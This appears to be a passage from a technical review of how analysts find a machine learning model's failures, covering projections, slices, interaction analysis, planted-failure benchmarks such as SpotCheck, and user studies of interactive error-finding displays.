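Error generally fell as the density of training examples rose, but many individual examples broke the pattern. *On the redundancy in large material datasets* (2023) makes the same point about a different set of new materials. Training data covered almost all of them on a UMAP map, but large errors occurred in the well-covered area too.

The edge of the data is hard to define in a space with many dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside it. By that definition, nearly every held-out example is beyond the edge, including those the model gets right. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation,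 and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that a network's internal activity occupies a space of few dimensions, where most test examples do fall inside the hull. He also found that being inside the hull does not seem to be what matters for generalization. A fringe on a map is therefore better read as a place with few training examples than as a border.

A band along a class boundary is a stripe of errors between two areas where the model predicts different classes. Wickham and colleagues locate the boundary by finding points where a classifier's two highest class probabilities are nearly equal. Colouring points by the difference between these probabilities separates near-ties from confident errors, which need an explanation other than closeness to the boundary.

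The stripe appears only if a drawn axis crosses the boundary. In *Hole or Grain?*, Laa, Cook and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to predict which part of Italy an olive oil came from, using four fatty acids. When they projected its predictions onto palmitoleic and stearic acid, the region for West Liguria was hidden among the others. A projection onto linoleic and arachidic acid revealed part of it.

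A pocket of wrong labels looks like a few red dots, where the prediction and label disagree, packed together among grey ones with the same predicted class. Suppose one depot's clock ran three hours fast for a week, so the delivery company recorded 40 punctual parcels as late. The model confidently predicts "on time" for all 40, and it correctly predicts similar parcels from other depots. The 40 parcels form a tight pocket on a map that includes depot and date, and checking their records can reveal the clock error, but they scatter on a plot of distance and weight.

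When errors follow a trend along one feature, the dots gradually become redder in one direction. There is no border to brush, so a chart of the error rate against the feature works better than a selection. If the rate climbs steadily from 2% at 0 km to 18% at 400 km, an analyst who brushes everything over 200 km will report 14% above that distance and 6% below it. Both rates are correct, but the 200 km cut-off is arbitrary.

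### An interaction that every two-feature plot hides

Wickham and colleagues give an example in which two groups separate cleanly in a scatterplot but overlap on each axis alone. Likewise, two groups can separate in three features but overlap in every scatterplot of two of them.

Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. The model errs 40% of the time when their product is positive and never otherwise, so its error rate is

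$$e(x)=0.2+0.2\,\mathrm{sign}(x_1x_2x_3).$$

Choose any spot on a plot of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Half the examples there have a positive $x_3$ and half a negative one. For one half the rate is 40%, for the other it is 0%, and the spot shows

$$\tfrac12\times 0.4+\tfrac12\times 0=0.2 .$$

Every plot of one or two features shows 20% everywhere. The plots are exact, and more data only makes them flatter.

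Brushing $x_3$ to positive values makes the sign of the product depend only on $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the errors separate by quadrant in the plot of those two. With 1,000 held-out examples, the brush leaves about 500, or about 125 per quadrant. Two opposite quadrants contain about 50 errors each, and the other two contain none.

The usual way to define such a pattern is the decomposition in Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), *SAILS*, a paper on finding interactions in learned models. With three features, it splits the error rate into a constant $c$ and seven terms, whose subscripts name the features they depend on:

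$$e=c+u_1+u_2+u_3+u_{12}+u_{13}+u_{23}+u_{123}.$$

Each term must average to zero over any one of its own features, so it contains only what the terms with fewer features do not explain. In the example, $c$ is 0.2, every one-feature and two-feature term is zero, and the three-feature term contains the whole pattern. If the example instead uses the product of $k$ features, every plot of $k-1$ of them is flat.

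Slanted views do better. The table gives the error rate along the sum $x_1+x_2+x_3$.

| Sum | Share of examples | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 2% | 0% |
| −2 to −1 | 15% | 17% |
| −1 to 0 | 33% | 30% |
| 0 to 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 1 to 2 | 15% | 23% |
| 2 to 3 | 2% | 40% |

The rates of 0% and 40% appear only at the extremes, where all three features have the same sign. These extremes contain only 4% of the examples. The rates in the middle are uneven too, because most examples with a sum just above zero have two positive features and one negative. An analyst would see that something is wrong but could hardly guess the rule from this zigzag.

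The view also has to mix the right three features in similar amounts. A table with 50 features has 19,600 possible triples, which would take an analyst 54 hours to view at ten seconds each. Plots of fewer features don't show which triple to try first. A search such as Divisi's, which extends the most promising short rules, has the same difficulty, because every rule with one or two of these features has an error rate of 20%.

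### A small region that the other dimensions dilute

The error rate can also be very high in a region that is too small to change the colour of any plot. For example, a model might have ten independent features, again uniform between −1 and 1, and always fail when all ten are between −0.5 and 0.5, but fail only 5% of the time elsewhere. The failing region contains $(1/2)^{10}$ of the inputs, or about 0.1%.

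On a plot of two of the features, the region lies inside the central square. A quarter of all examples fall in that square, but only one in 256 of those also has the other eight features in their middle halves. The error rate in the square is

$$0.05+\frac{0.95}{256}\approx 5.4\% .$$

With 10,000 held-out examples, the square contains about 2,500, and a 5% error rate would produce 125 errors there. The hidden region adds 9 errors, which is less than the typical chance variation of 11. The difference in error rate between the square and its surroundings would reach two standard errors only with more than 70,000 examples.

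Suppose the analyst somehow knows which features to brush and restricts them to their middle halves one after another.

| Features brushed | Examples left of 10,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 625 | 6.5% |
| 6 | 156 | 10.9% |
| 8 | 39 | 28.8% |
| 9 | 20 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |

The first four correct steps raise the error rate by less than 1.5 points, so an analyst following the error rate would have no reason to choose them over other steps. By the time the rate is high enough to notice, only a few dozen examples remain, and a search through many groups that small will also find some with high error rates by chance.

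Projections make this worse by crowding examples into the centre. Laa, Cook and Lee (2020), in *Burning sage*, work out by how much for points spread evenly through a ball of radius $R$ in $p$ dimensions. The share that lands within radius $r$ of the centre on a flat projection is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{p/2},$$

while the share that really lies within $r$ of the centre is $(r/R)^p$. In ten dimensions with $r=R/2$, 76% of the dots land in the inner disc, but only 0.1% of the points are in the inner ball. If a model failed on the inner ball, its errors would lie under hundreds of times as many other dots.

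Laa and colleagues' remedy is to stretch the middle of the projection so that equal volumes in the original space take up equal areas on the screen. They tried it on hand-drawn sketches of bananas, cacti and crabs. In the ordinary tour, the other drawings covered the cacti near the centre. In the stretched tour, the three classes had visibly separate centres and the bananas split into two subgroups. But the stretching only moves each dot outwards by an amount that depends on its distance from the centre, so two examples that land on the same spot still overlap afterwards.

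### Why most projections look alike

Examples in a high-dimensional feature space usually form a similar round blob from almost every angle. *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1984) proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, or bell-shaped. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the result for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

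Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, showed exactly when this happens. Let $X$ and $\tilde X$ be two examples drawn independently from data with $q$ dimensions. As $q$ grows, most projections approach a standard bell curve if and only if

$$\frac{\|X\|^2}{q}\to 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{X\cdot\tilde X}{q}\to 0 .$$

Most low-dimensional projections of the data approach a bell curve when all examples are about equally far from the centre and any two point in nearly perpendicular directions. If the distances vary, the projections approach a mixture of bell curves of different widths. Independent features with similar spreads and averages near zero meet both conditions, whatever the shape of their distributions.

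Errors and correct predictions can both meet the conditions, and then the two groups look like the same blob from most angles. Suppose there are 400 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are shifted from the correct predictions by 4 standard deviations in one direction. The two groups barely overlap when projected onto that direction. Along a random direction, the shift is typically $4/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.2 standard deviations, which is too small to see in a plot.

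PCA can also miss the shift, even though it does not choose directions at random. If the errors are 1% of 10,000 examples, the shift raises the variance along its direction from 1 to 1.16. Chance alone raises the largest variance in a sample of that size to about 1.44, so the first axes would be noise.

Labels can make a failure easy to find by calculation even when it is nearly impossible to find by looking at unlabelled projections. The analyst subtracts the average of the correct predictions from the average of the 100 errors and projects everything onto the resulting direction. The noise in the errors' average has a length of about 2, compared with 4 for the shift, so the direction is close to the true one, and new errors would land about 3.6 standard deviations from the correct predictions.

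A clean separation in a projection, including one found by a guided tour, means little when features outnumber examples. *High dimensionality* (2019) demonstrates this with 62 tissue samples and 2,000 gene measurements, starting from a chosen picture with normal and tumour samples on separate sides and finding a projection that resembles it.

Dümbgen and Zerial warn against concluding that a dataset is Gaussian because several projections look that way. The same caution applies to a model's errors, since a dozen random projections that show nothing unusual rule out very little. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) adds that data very far from Gaussian can have nearly Gaussian projections. This effect weakens as the projection gains dimensions, but a screen can show only two or three.

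### Scattered errors, identical inputs and regions without data

Sometimes a plot shows no pattern in a model's errors because there is none. If the model fails on a random 5% of inputs, the errors follow the density of the data, and any further clustering is random. No description of the failing inputs will predict errors on new data better than chance, and the only way to lower the error rate is to improve the model generally.

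On plots of one or two features, such errors look exactly like the three-feature interaction. One way to tell them apart is to train a second model on all the features to predict where the first one errs. If the second model beats a constant guess on fresh examples, the errors have a pattern. Otherwise, they may be random, or the second model may have had too few errors to learn from.

Errors can also be unavoidable in only some parts of the feature space. Two parcels may have the same recorded distance, weight and hour, but one arrives late because its van had a flat tyre. If a share $p$ of parcels with identical records arrive late, no model that uses only those records can have an error rate on them below the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. On the plot, their red and grey dots overlap, as they also do when a representation merges two groups that a better one would separate. The analyst can look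 for another recorded attribute that separates the red dots from the grey ones. If people assigned the labels, a second person can relabel the same inputs, and frequent disagreement suggests that the answer itself is uncertain.

A region without held-out examples has no dots in the plot. If one in 10,000 of the inputs a model will receive is of a certain kind, a held-out set of 10,000 random examples contains none of that kind with probability $(1-0.0001)^{10000}$, or about 37%. A larger sample would help there, but not if all the data came from summer and the model fails in snow.

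The island of alloys was once such a region. The 2018 test set gave an error of 0.022 because it contained hardly any such alloys, and a map of its errors would have had an empty area where the island later appeared. Li and colleagues point out that analysts can spot the danger by plotting new inputs on the same map as the training data, before anyone computes the correct energies.

They also compared the predictions of different types of model on the new alloys, which split into two clusters according to how much the models disagreed. The neural network and a model made of decision trees differed by 0.69 eV per atom on average in one cluster and by 0.07 in the other. Neither check needs labels.

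### Conditioning and slices

Brushing one feature solved the three-feature example because it removed the mixing. The R package condvis2, which Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021) describe in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, does this for many features at once. The user picks one or two features to draw and fixes all the others at chosen values. The plot shows the model's prediction as a curve or surface, together with the examples whose other features are close to the fixed values. An example at distance $d$ from those values has the weight

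$$s=\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the software fades its dot as $s$ falls, until it disappears at distance $\sigma$.

Most combinations of values have no examples near them, so the package offers tours that stop at useful places. One tour visits the centres of clusters, another the examples with the largest errors, and a third the examples on which several models disagree most. A tour of the largest errors is a good way to find a suspicious slice, but it selects failures on purpose, so the share of errors along it does not measure the model's error rate.

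The difficulty is that a slice may contain few records. Hurley and colleagues took datasets of 2,000 records with 15 numeric features and visited 30 slices in each. When the features were independent and evenly spread, a slice showed about one record. Real data are more clustered, and slices at cluster centres showed an average of 23 records for decathlon results and 34 for a set of house sales. That is enough to notice a poor fit there, but a failure rate estimated from 23 records is very uncertain. Hurley and colleagues consider the approach useful for up to 30 features.

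A slice tour combines conditioning with moving projections. In *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, Laa, Cook and Valencia keep the ordinary tour but highlight only the examples close to the current plane. If the plane has axes $a_1$ and $a_2$ and passes through the centre of the data, the distance of an example $x$ from it is

$$\|x-(x\cdot a_1)a_1-(x\cdot a_2)a_2\| ,$$

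and the software highlights the example if this is below a thickness $h$. One of their demonstrations is an artificial dataset about pollen grains in five dimensions, made for a 1986 competition. Ordinary projections usually conceal its centre. A very thin slice reveals a structure there, and zooming in shows that the points spell the word "EUREKA".

In the three-feature example, a thin slice along $x_1$ and $x_2$ through the centre still shows a 20% error rate everywhere, because it includes examples with $x_3$ just above and just below zero. To reveal the failure, the slice has to move off the centre, which the software allows, or the plane has to tilt. A thin slice through the centre, perpendicular to the direction $(1, 1, 1)$, shows six wedges whose error rates alternate between 40% and 0%. A slice tour passes through many tilted planes, so with only three features it would probably reveal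 this pattern quickly.

More features make the slices empty. For points spread evenly through a ball, the share inside a slice is

$$\frac12\left(\frac hR\right)^{p-2}\left(p-(p-2)\frac{h^2}{R^2}\right).$$

A slice with a thickness of a tenth of the radius contains 15% of the points in three dimensions, 2% in four and 0.2% in five. In ten dimensions it contains one point in 20 million. To compensate, the software makes slices thicker as the number of dimensions grows. Its default slice in ten dimensions is three quarters of the radius thick and contains 28% of the points, so it hides much of what an ordinary projection hides.

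### Automatic search and new test inputs

Software can search for revealing slices automatically. Laa and colleagues divide the plane into cells and compare the share $s_k$ of the slice's examples that fall in cell $k$ with the share $c_k$ of the examples outside the slice. The score of a slice is the sum of $c_k-s_k$ over the cells where this difference exceeds what chance would produce. A high score means the slice has a hole that the projection hides. The software then rotates the plane to raise the score.

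To find the region of a predicted class, they delete all the sampled points with that prediction and look for the hole. An analyst could also delete a model's errors and look for holes among its correct predictions. In the ten-feature example, the model always fails in the region, so deletion would leave a hole, but the slices would contain too few examples to show it. In the three-feature example, deletion would only thin out the cells where the model errs 40% of the time, which gives a weaker signal.

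SAILS, a method by Heiß and colleagues, searches for interactions between features before plotting anything. It divides one feature's range into intervals and, for every example in an interval, computes how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from one end of the interval to the other. If the feature acted alone, this change would be the same for every example. Any variation must come from other features, so SAILS fits a smooth curve for each of them and tests which curves explain the variation. It then plots the interactions it finds in a form suited to their shape.

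SAILS analyses a model's predictions, so an analyst studying errors would first need a separate model that predicts those errors. SAILS performed well on pairs of features in simulations, but it has limits when features are strongly correlated or when three or more interact.

The three-feature example shows why. When $x_1$ crosses zero, the error rate jumps by 40 points, up or down depending on the signs of $x_2$ and $x_3$ together. Separate curves for $x_2$ and $x_3$ average these jumps to zero, and the tests would find nothing. Heiß and colleagues recommend checking how much of the variation the curves explain. Here, a poor fit would be a sign that a larger interaction may be present.

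All these methods rearrange the examples an analyst already has. For a region with no data, or only ten examples, the remedy is to make new inputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text-to-image models in *Failure Atlas*. They combined 758 things, such as a dog, with up to two of 437 attributes, such as jumping, and had the model under test generate 25 images for each combination. A second model judged whether the images matched the combination. A combination counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of the judgements found a match.

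The search tested 439,467 of about 7.4 million possible combinations for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, which took about 11 million images. It skipped every extension of a combination that had already failed, so it would not test "jumping dog" if "dog" had failed. It found 247,430 failures. Of the tested combinations of one thing and one attribute, 84% failed.

Such a search tests inputs that no one had collected, but only combinations of the things and attributes its designers listed. It stops at two attributes, so it misses failures that need three, as does a plot with too few features. The skipping rule assumes that more attributes make an image harder to draw. Chen and colleagues mention a rare exception, in which a model might do better on "a red strawberry" than on "a strawberry". The counts also depend on the 80% threshold and on a judge that makes mistakes. The method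 suits image generators because the prompt specifies what the picture should contain. For a model that reads X-rays or predicts deliveries, every new input needs a correct answer from another source.

### What a blank view implies

In the table, a view is blank if it has no area where errors are clearly more frequent than elsewhere.

| Pattern | What reveals it | A blank view implies | It does not imply |
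|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cluster of errors | A map of a space in which the group stands apart | No large, distinct group fails in this space | That no group would stand out in another space |
| Errors at the edge of the data | Training and held-out examples on one map | Errors do not gather where training examples are few | That the model is right where they are many |
| Band along a class boundary | An axis that crosses the boundary, or colour by the two highest probabilities | Errors do not follow the boundary as drawn | That they would not from another angle |
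| Pocket of wrong labels | A map that includes what the mislabelled examples share | No visible batch of conflicting labels | That the labels are correct |
| Trend along one feature | The error rate charted against that feature | The feature has little effect by itself | That it has no effect in combination with others |
| Interaction of three features | Brushing one and plotting the other two | No strong pattern in the drawn features alone | That the errors are random |
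| Small region defined by many features | Conditioning on most of those features, or new test inputs | No large region fails badly | That no small region does |
| Scattered errors | No plot; a second model fails to predict the errors | Consistent with randomness | That the errors are random |
| Region without held-out data | New inputs drawn on the same map, then labelled | Nothing | That the model works there |

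## How often people and tools find the true failure

Researchers can measure how often a method finds the true failure only if they know what that failure is. For an ordinary model they don't, because nobody can list every kind of input and test the model on each. Some researchers therefore train a model to fail on inputs they choose, then check whether a tool or a person finds the failure. Others ask people to describe the failures of an ordinary model and test each description on more examples.

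### Planted failures

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, by Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, introduces SpotCheck, a test that uses synthetic images. Each image has a plain or speckled background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles or text in two sizes, two colours and two textures. The researchers train ResNet-18, a small image network, to predict whether a square is present. They pick one to three kinds of image, such as striped squares with orange text on a speckled background, and give every training image of those kinds the wrong label. The trained networks were right on 99% of the other images and on almost none of the chosen ones, so the researchers knew all their failures.

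Milder ways of planting a failure worked less well. In a trial with 50 sets of images, mislabelling half of the chosen kinds produced every intended failure in 36 networks, but mislabelling 30% did so in only 5. Leaving the chosen kinds out of the training data never worked, because the networks recognised squares in combinations they had not seen.

Each tool under test received correctly labelled test images that contained squares and could return up to ten groups of them. If $\hat\Phi_k$ is a returned group and $\Phi_m$ is a planted failure, the group's precision is

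$$\frac{|\hat\Phi_k\cap\Phi_m|}{|\hat\Phi_k|} .$$

A group belongs to a failure if at least 80% of the group's images come from that failure (a precision of at least 0.8). The tool has found the failure if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the failure's images. The discovery rate is the share of planted failures that the tool finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted failure.

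Suppose a planted failure consists of 100 images and a tool returns three separate groups. Group A has 50 images, 45 of them from the failure; group B has 30, 15 of them from the failure; and group C has 45, 40 of them from the failure. A and C belong to the failure, while B is a false discovery. The scoring combines A and C because a person who saw both could work out what they have in common. Together they contain 85 of the failure's images, so the tool has found it.

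The test covered 100 networks with synthetic images and 65 with photographs.

| Tool | Where it looks for groups | Found, synthetic images | False discoveries, synthetic images | Found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | A two-dimensional map of the model's own representation | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | The model's own representation | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP's representation | 64% | 7% | 38% |
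| Barlow | The representation of a separate network | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The false discovery rates understate the share of false groups a user would see. They count returned groups only as far down the list as is needed for the score, and they leave out networks for which the tool found nothing. A user who reads all ten groups when there are at most three failures to find could see many more false ones.

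PlaneSpot is the tool closest to brushing a map. It uses scvis, a relative of t-SNE, to place all images of one class on a plane. It then adds the model's confidence in that class as a third coordinate and fits bell-shaped clusters to the points. Confidence serves the same purpose here as colour on an analyst's map. On the 20 networks that the researchers used to tune the tool, PlaneSpot found 57% of the failures from the map positions alone and 95% when it also gave confidence a small weight.

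In this test, PlaneSpot found about 85% of the failures when it reduced the data to two or four dimensions, 66% with eight, and 53% with sixteen. Ordinary t-SNE did as well as scvis, while PCA found 70%. Clustering is easier in fewer dimensions, and for these failures that advantage outweighed the distortion from reducing the data.

These planted failures may also be unusually easy to find, because the model is wrong on nearly every image of the planted kind and right on nearly every other image. Its confidence alone nearly separates the failing images from the rest. A natural failure, where the model might be right 60% of the time, gives a much weaker signal. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted failures resemble natural ones.

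For the photographs, the researchers used COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and trained networks to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. They again used wrong labels to plant failures, such as "zebras" or "elephants with people", and kept only the 65 of 90 networks that learned to fail as intended. They also lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5, so the fall from 88% to 48% understates how much harder photographs are. The false discovery rate is unknown for photographs, because the networks probably had natural failures too.

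PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on photographs is not large, given that each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points. On a third set of images, where the planted failures were species of bird and the thresholds were even more lenient, PlaneSpot found 61%, Domino 57% and Spotlight 56%. Much of Domino's weakness on synthetic images came from CLIP, which was trained mostly on photographs. When the researchers ran Domino's clustering on the model's own representation instead, its discovery rate rose from 64% to 80%.

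The researchers tuned the settings of all the tools on models with known failures. Someone with an ordinary model cannot do this, yet the settings can affect which failures a tool finds. Spotlight found the same share of failures overall with two different settings, but the results differed clearly in whether those failures were broad or narrow.

### Several failures, narrow failures and odd shapes

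Every tool found a smaller share of the failures when a network had two or three of them, on both synthetic images and photographs. This was usually because the tools merged several failures into one group. Of the images in the failures PlaneSpot missed, 57% were in groups that mixed several planted failures, and 42% were in groups with too many images that belonged to no failure.

To check whether the map caused the merging, the researchers looked at the maps for the ten networks where PlaneSpot had merged the most. In eight of them, the planted failures were easy to tell apart by eye, so the clustering had joined failures that were separate on the map. This is some of the best evidence that a person with a brush could do better than an algorithm on the same map. However, the researchers knew which images belonged to which failure, and an analyst would have to notice the gap between two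 red patches without that help.

Narrow failures were also harder to find. On synthetic images, each feature added to a failure's definition roughly halves the number of images that fit, and every tool except Spotlight found fewer of the failures defined by seven features than of those defined by five. This is partly because dilution hides small regions in any plot. PlaneSpot's clustering makes them harder still to find, because its method for choosing the number of clusters penalises each extra one, so a handful of images may not get their own cluster. On photographs, Domino found more failures than PlaneSpot when a network had a single broad failure, and the two did about equally well when it had a single narrow one.

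Plumb and colleagues then examined maps for networks that nobody had tampered with, looking for nine failures reported in earlier research. They could see eight. One was the failure on blond men, whom a clustering method in *No Subclass Left Behind* had mixed with several times as many women. A standard clustering algorithm would probably miss several of the eight because of their shapes. For example, photographs of frisbees without dogs or people looked more like scattered outliers than a cluster. Photographs of ties without people were in separate places, with cats wearing ties apart from the rest, so describing that failure fully required combining the groups.

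The inspection also corrected an earlier finding. Previous work had reported that a network relied on people's hands to recognise the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with. On the map, confidence was low mainly for tench under water. The researchers then collected 40 new web photographs each of tench in people's hands, in nets and under water, and the network recognised 40, 39 and 35 of them respectively. These results support the narrower claim that the network has trouble mainly with tench under water, but the gap of about 12 percentage points is too small to count as a failure under the 20-point threshold in Johnson and colleagues' study.

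The researchers knew what to look for in all nine cases, but the ninth, a weakness on tiger cats not shown in close-up, still did not appear on the map.

### Whether people describe the failure correctly

SpotCheck tests whether a tool returns the right images, but someone still has to work out what the images have in common. To measure how well people do this, Johnson and colleagues recruited 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience and showed them groups of photographs that had been run through a ResNet-18 with no planted failures. The groups covered airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, four groups came from PlaneSpot, four came from Domino, and four were random samples of the photographs in which the network had missed the object.

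Three participants saw each of the 60 groups, without knowing which method had produced it. For each group, a participant looked at up to 20 photographs, wrote one description of where the network does badly, and marked the photographs that fitted the description. The researchers could check 136 of the 180 descriptions and counted a description as correct if the performance gap was more than 20 percentage points.

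Participants were right 35% of the time with random errors, 49% with PlaneSpot's groups and 73% with Domino's. These figures depend on how the researchers found matching photographs and what they compared them with.

| Source of the group | Compared with retrieved photographs of the object | Compared with all photographs of the object | Search favouring the full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
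| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The order is the same in every column, so the finding that Domino helped most is fairly secure. How often people find a true failure with Domino is much less certain, with estimates ranging from about 50% to nearly 90%.

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's groups may still have helped, because the study was small. If people were truly right 35% of the time with one method and 49% with another, a study would need about 190 descriptions per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Johnson and colleagues had about 45. They also treated the descriptions as independent, although each participant wrote 12 of them and each group had three readers. This may make the significant result look stronger than it is.

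PlaneSpot found more planted failures than Domino in SpotCheck, but Domino's groups led people to more correct descriptions. The two tools' groups were about equally easy to describe. Participants marked an average of 12.8 of 20 photographs as fitting their description with PlaneSpot and 12.9 with Domino, against 8.8 with random errors. Ranking tools by how many planted failures they find may not predict which will help people, though the difference in correct descriptions could be due to chance.

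Descriptions that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of groups from the two tools. The likely reason is the bias in the zebra example, where a tool picks out the errors from a kind of photograph that the model mostly gets right.

The three readers also often disagreed. For 25% of the groups from the two tools, all three wrote descriptions with the same meaning, such as "broccoli on pizza". For 30%, all three descriptions differed in meaning. Two annotators compared the descriptions and counted a pair as the same if either of them thought so, so agreement would have been lower under a stricter rule. An analyst working alone is therefore likely to write a description that a colleague with the same photographs would not.

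The study could not show how many of the network's failures people missed, because nobody knew how many it had. Several participants wanted to see more than the 20 photographs, and one wanted to retrieve other photographs to check how good a description was. An interactive display lets people do both.

### People working with interactive displays

In three sets of experiments, people searched for errors themselves with a linked display, and researchers compared the results with some simpler method.

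In *AnchorViz* (2018), Chen, Suh and colleagues tested a circular display of web pages. The user drags a page to the rim of the circle, where it becomes an anchor, and pages with similar words move towards it. Colour shows whether the model classifies a page as about cooking. If a page classified as about cooking sits near an anchor made from restaurant menus, it is probably an error and worth opening.

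The researchers deliberately weakened the model by removing 25 of its 37 features, such as the one for kitchen appliances. It then misclassified 25.5% of 3,691 unlabelled pages. Sixteen employees of a software company each used the display for 20 minutes and found 40.9 errors on average, though this varied widely. One of the automatic methods used for comparison picked the pages that the model was least sure about for labelling, and 47.8% of those pages were errors. All but one participant had a higher share of errors among the pages they found.

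Some errors occurred because the model had no suitable feature to avoid them. The researchers identified these by adding each misclassified page to the training data with its correct label and checking whether the retrained model still got it wrong. Only 8.7% of the pages that the model was least sure about were errors of this kind. Again, all but one participant found a higher share than any of the automatic methods did.

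However, this comparison favours the display. Participants were looking for pages on which they disagreed with the model, and could read a page before deciding whether it belonged in their collection, while the automatic methods chose pages without knowing the correct answers. The extra errors also did not always help the model. Retraining on the pages people found worked better than retraining on the model's least certain pages for all 16 participants, but better than retraining on random pages for only 3. Chen and colleagues had planned to test people using both the display and an automatic method, but dropped this test after a pilot in which learning the tool took too long.

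Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) ran such a comparison on a different task in *AnchorViz*, an extended version of the same work. Fourteen people each built two classifiers from scratch, one for newsgroup messages about cars and one for messages about gun politics. They built one with the display and the other with a keyword search and a list of the messages with the least certain predictions. The order and the topics varied between participants. The classifiers reached similar accuracy, but people needed fewer labels with the display and wrote features that generalised better. The experiment measured the quality of the finished classifiers, not how many known failures people found.

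Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ESCAPE*, came closer to a test with known answers. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs after removing photographs from the training set so that, for example, grass appeared mostly with dogs. The network then tended to mistake cats on grass for dogs. The display plots the photographs, and users can select a region and compare the images there by true and predicted class. They can then define a concept, such as grass, and see how strongly the network links it to each class.

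Eleven people used this display. Another eleven had a table of correct and incorrect predictions for each class and a list of images with their true class, predicted class and confidence. The researchers had planted five links between a concept and a class, and they counted how many people in each group named each link.

| Planted link | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the table and list |
|---|---|---|
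| Cage and cat | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass and dog | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Person and dog | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink object and cat | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue and dog | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

Across all five links, the ESCAPE group made 22 of 55 possible discoveries (40%), and the other group made 8 (15%). Ahn and colleagues put the precision of people's answers at 0.75, so about a quarter of the links people named had not been planted. The two links that almost nobody found were also the weakest in the training data, which agrees with SpotCheck's finding that some failures are much harder to find than others.

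The groups were small. For cages and grass, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% and 2% of the time, respectively, so neither result would pass a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons. The experiment also compares a complete system with a very plain one, so it cannot show whether the plot, the concept tools or something else made the difference.

In the third experiment, Song, Ramos and Bodik (*Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, 2023) used 40 minutes of video from a hospital construction site and models that detect workers and estimate how large they appear in the picture. One view plots a model's scores along a timeline, where a sudden dip may mark an error. Another is a scatterplot of one model's scores against another's, where frames stand out if the two models disagree about whether a worker is present.

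Ten people had these views and a query language, and ten had only the query language, with a researcher on hand to help write queries. Both groups had 20 minutes for each model. The researchers sorted participants' explanations for the errors into 11 patterns, such as motion blur or poor light.

With the views, participants collected about 22 images each for the model that judges size, against 7 without them. For the model that detects workers, they collected about 36 with the views and 16 without. More participants also identified each pattern when they had the views, on average 5.6 of the 10 against 3.6 for the first model and 6.4 against 4.3 for the second. People with the views reported less mental effort. Song and colleagues report no significance test for the numbers of images or patterns.

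The image counts overstate the difference in what people learned. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so someone who finds one error on a timeline can collect a dozen more in seconds, and the researchers suspect the timeline helped in this way. The patterns are a better measure, but they were the participants' own guesses. A participant might blame motion blur for an error even if the model does no worse on blurred frames in general. Johnson and colleagues found this kind of mistake in about half of the descriptions in their study.

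### What newer work adds

These experiments, from 2018 to 2023, used small models. The cooking classifier had 12 features, and the image classifiers were mostly ResNets, a design from 2015. The results are weak evidence of how well people would find the failures of a current language model, whose outputs are harder to mark as right or wrong.

More recent work has mostly improved the automatic side. *CB-SLICE*, from 2026, works on concept bottleneck models, which let a researcher change one concept's value and see what happens to the prediction. For concept $i$, which the model considers present with probability $\hat c_i$, the method computes

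$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y) ,$$

where $\hat y$ is the original prediction, $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ are the predictions with the concept switched off and on, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A concept with a high average $T_i$ over the errors has a strong influence on them. The method clusters the errors by these influential concepts alone and then repeats the switching to find which concepts hold each cluster together.

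On several benchmarks, CB-SLICE recovered well-known biases better than earlier tools did. These benchmarks contain only documented biases, so they cannot be used to measure how many of the other groups a tool returns are false. CB-SLICE also clusters only the examples that the model got wrong. It ranks the clusters by how consistently the model makes the same mistake in them and how similar their members are, with a penalty for very small clusters. This ranking does not measure the error rate on all inputs of that kind. Johnson and colleagues found that how well a description fit did not indicate whether it was correct, so a high rank is a reason to test a cluster, not evidence that the model fails there.

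GH-ESD (2025) includes a statistical test of this kind. The study by Stringham and colleagues is the nearest equivalent to SpotCheck for failures of language models themselves, and the quality of the descriptions in it also varied greatly between tests.

Work on newer interactive tools, such as Divisi, Embedding Atlas and Hodoscope, has not measured how often people find a known failure with them.

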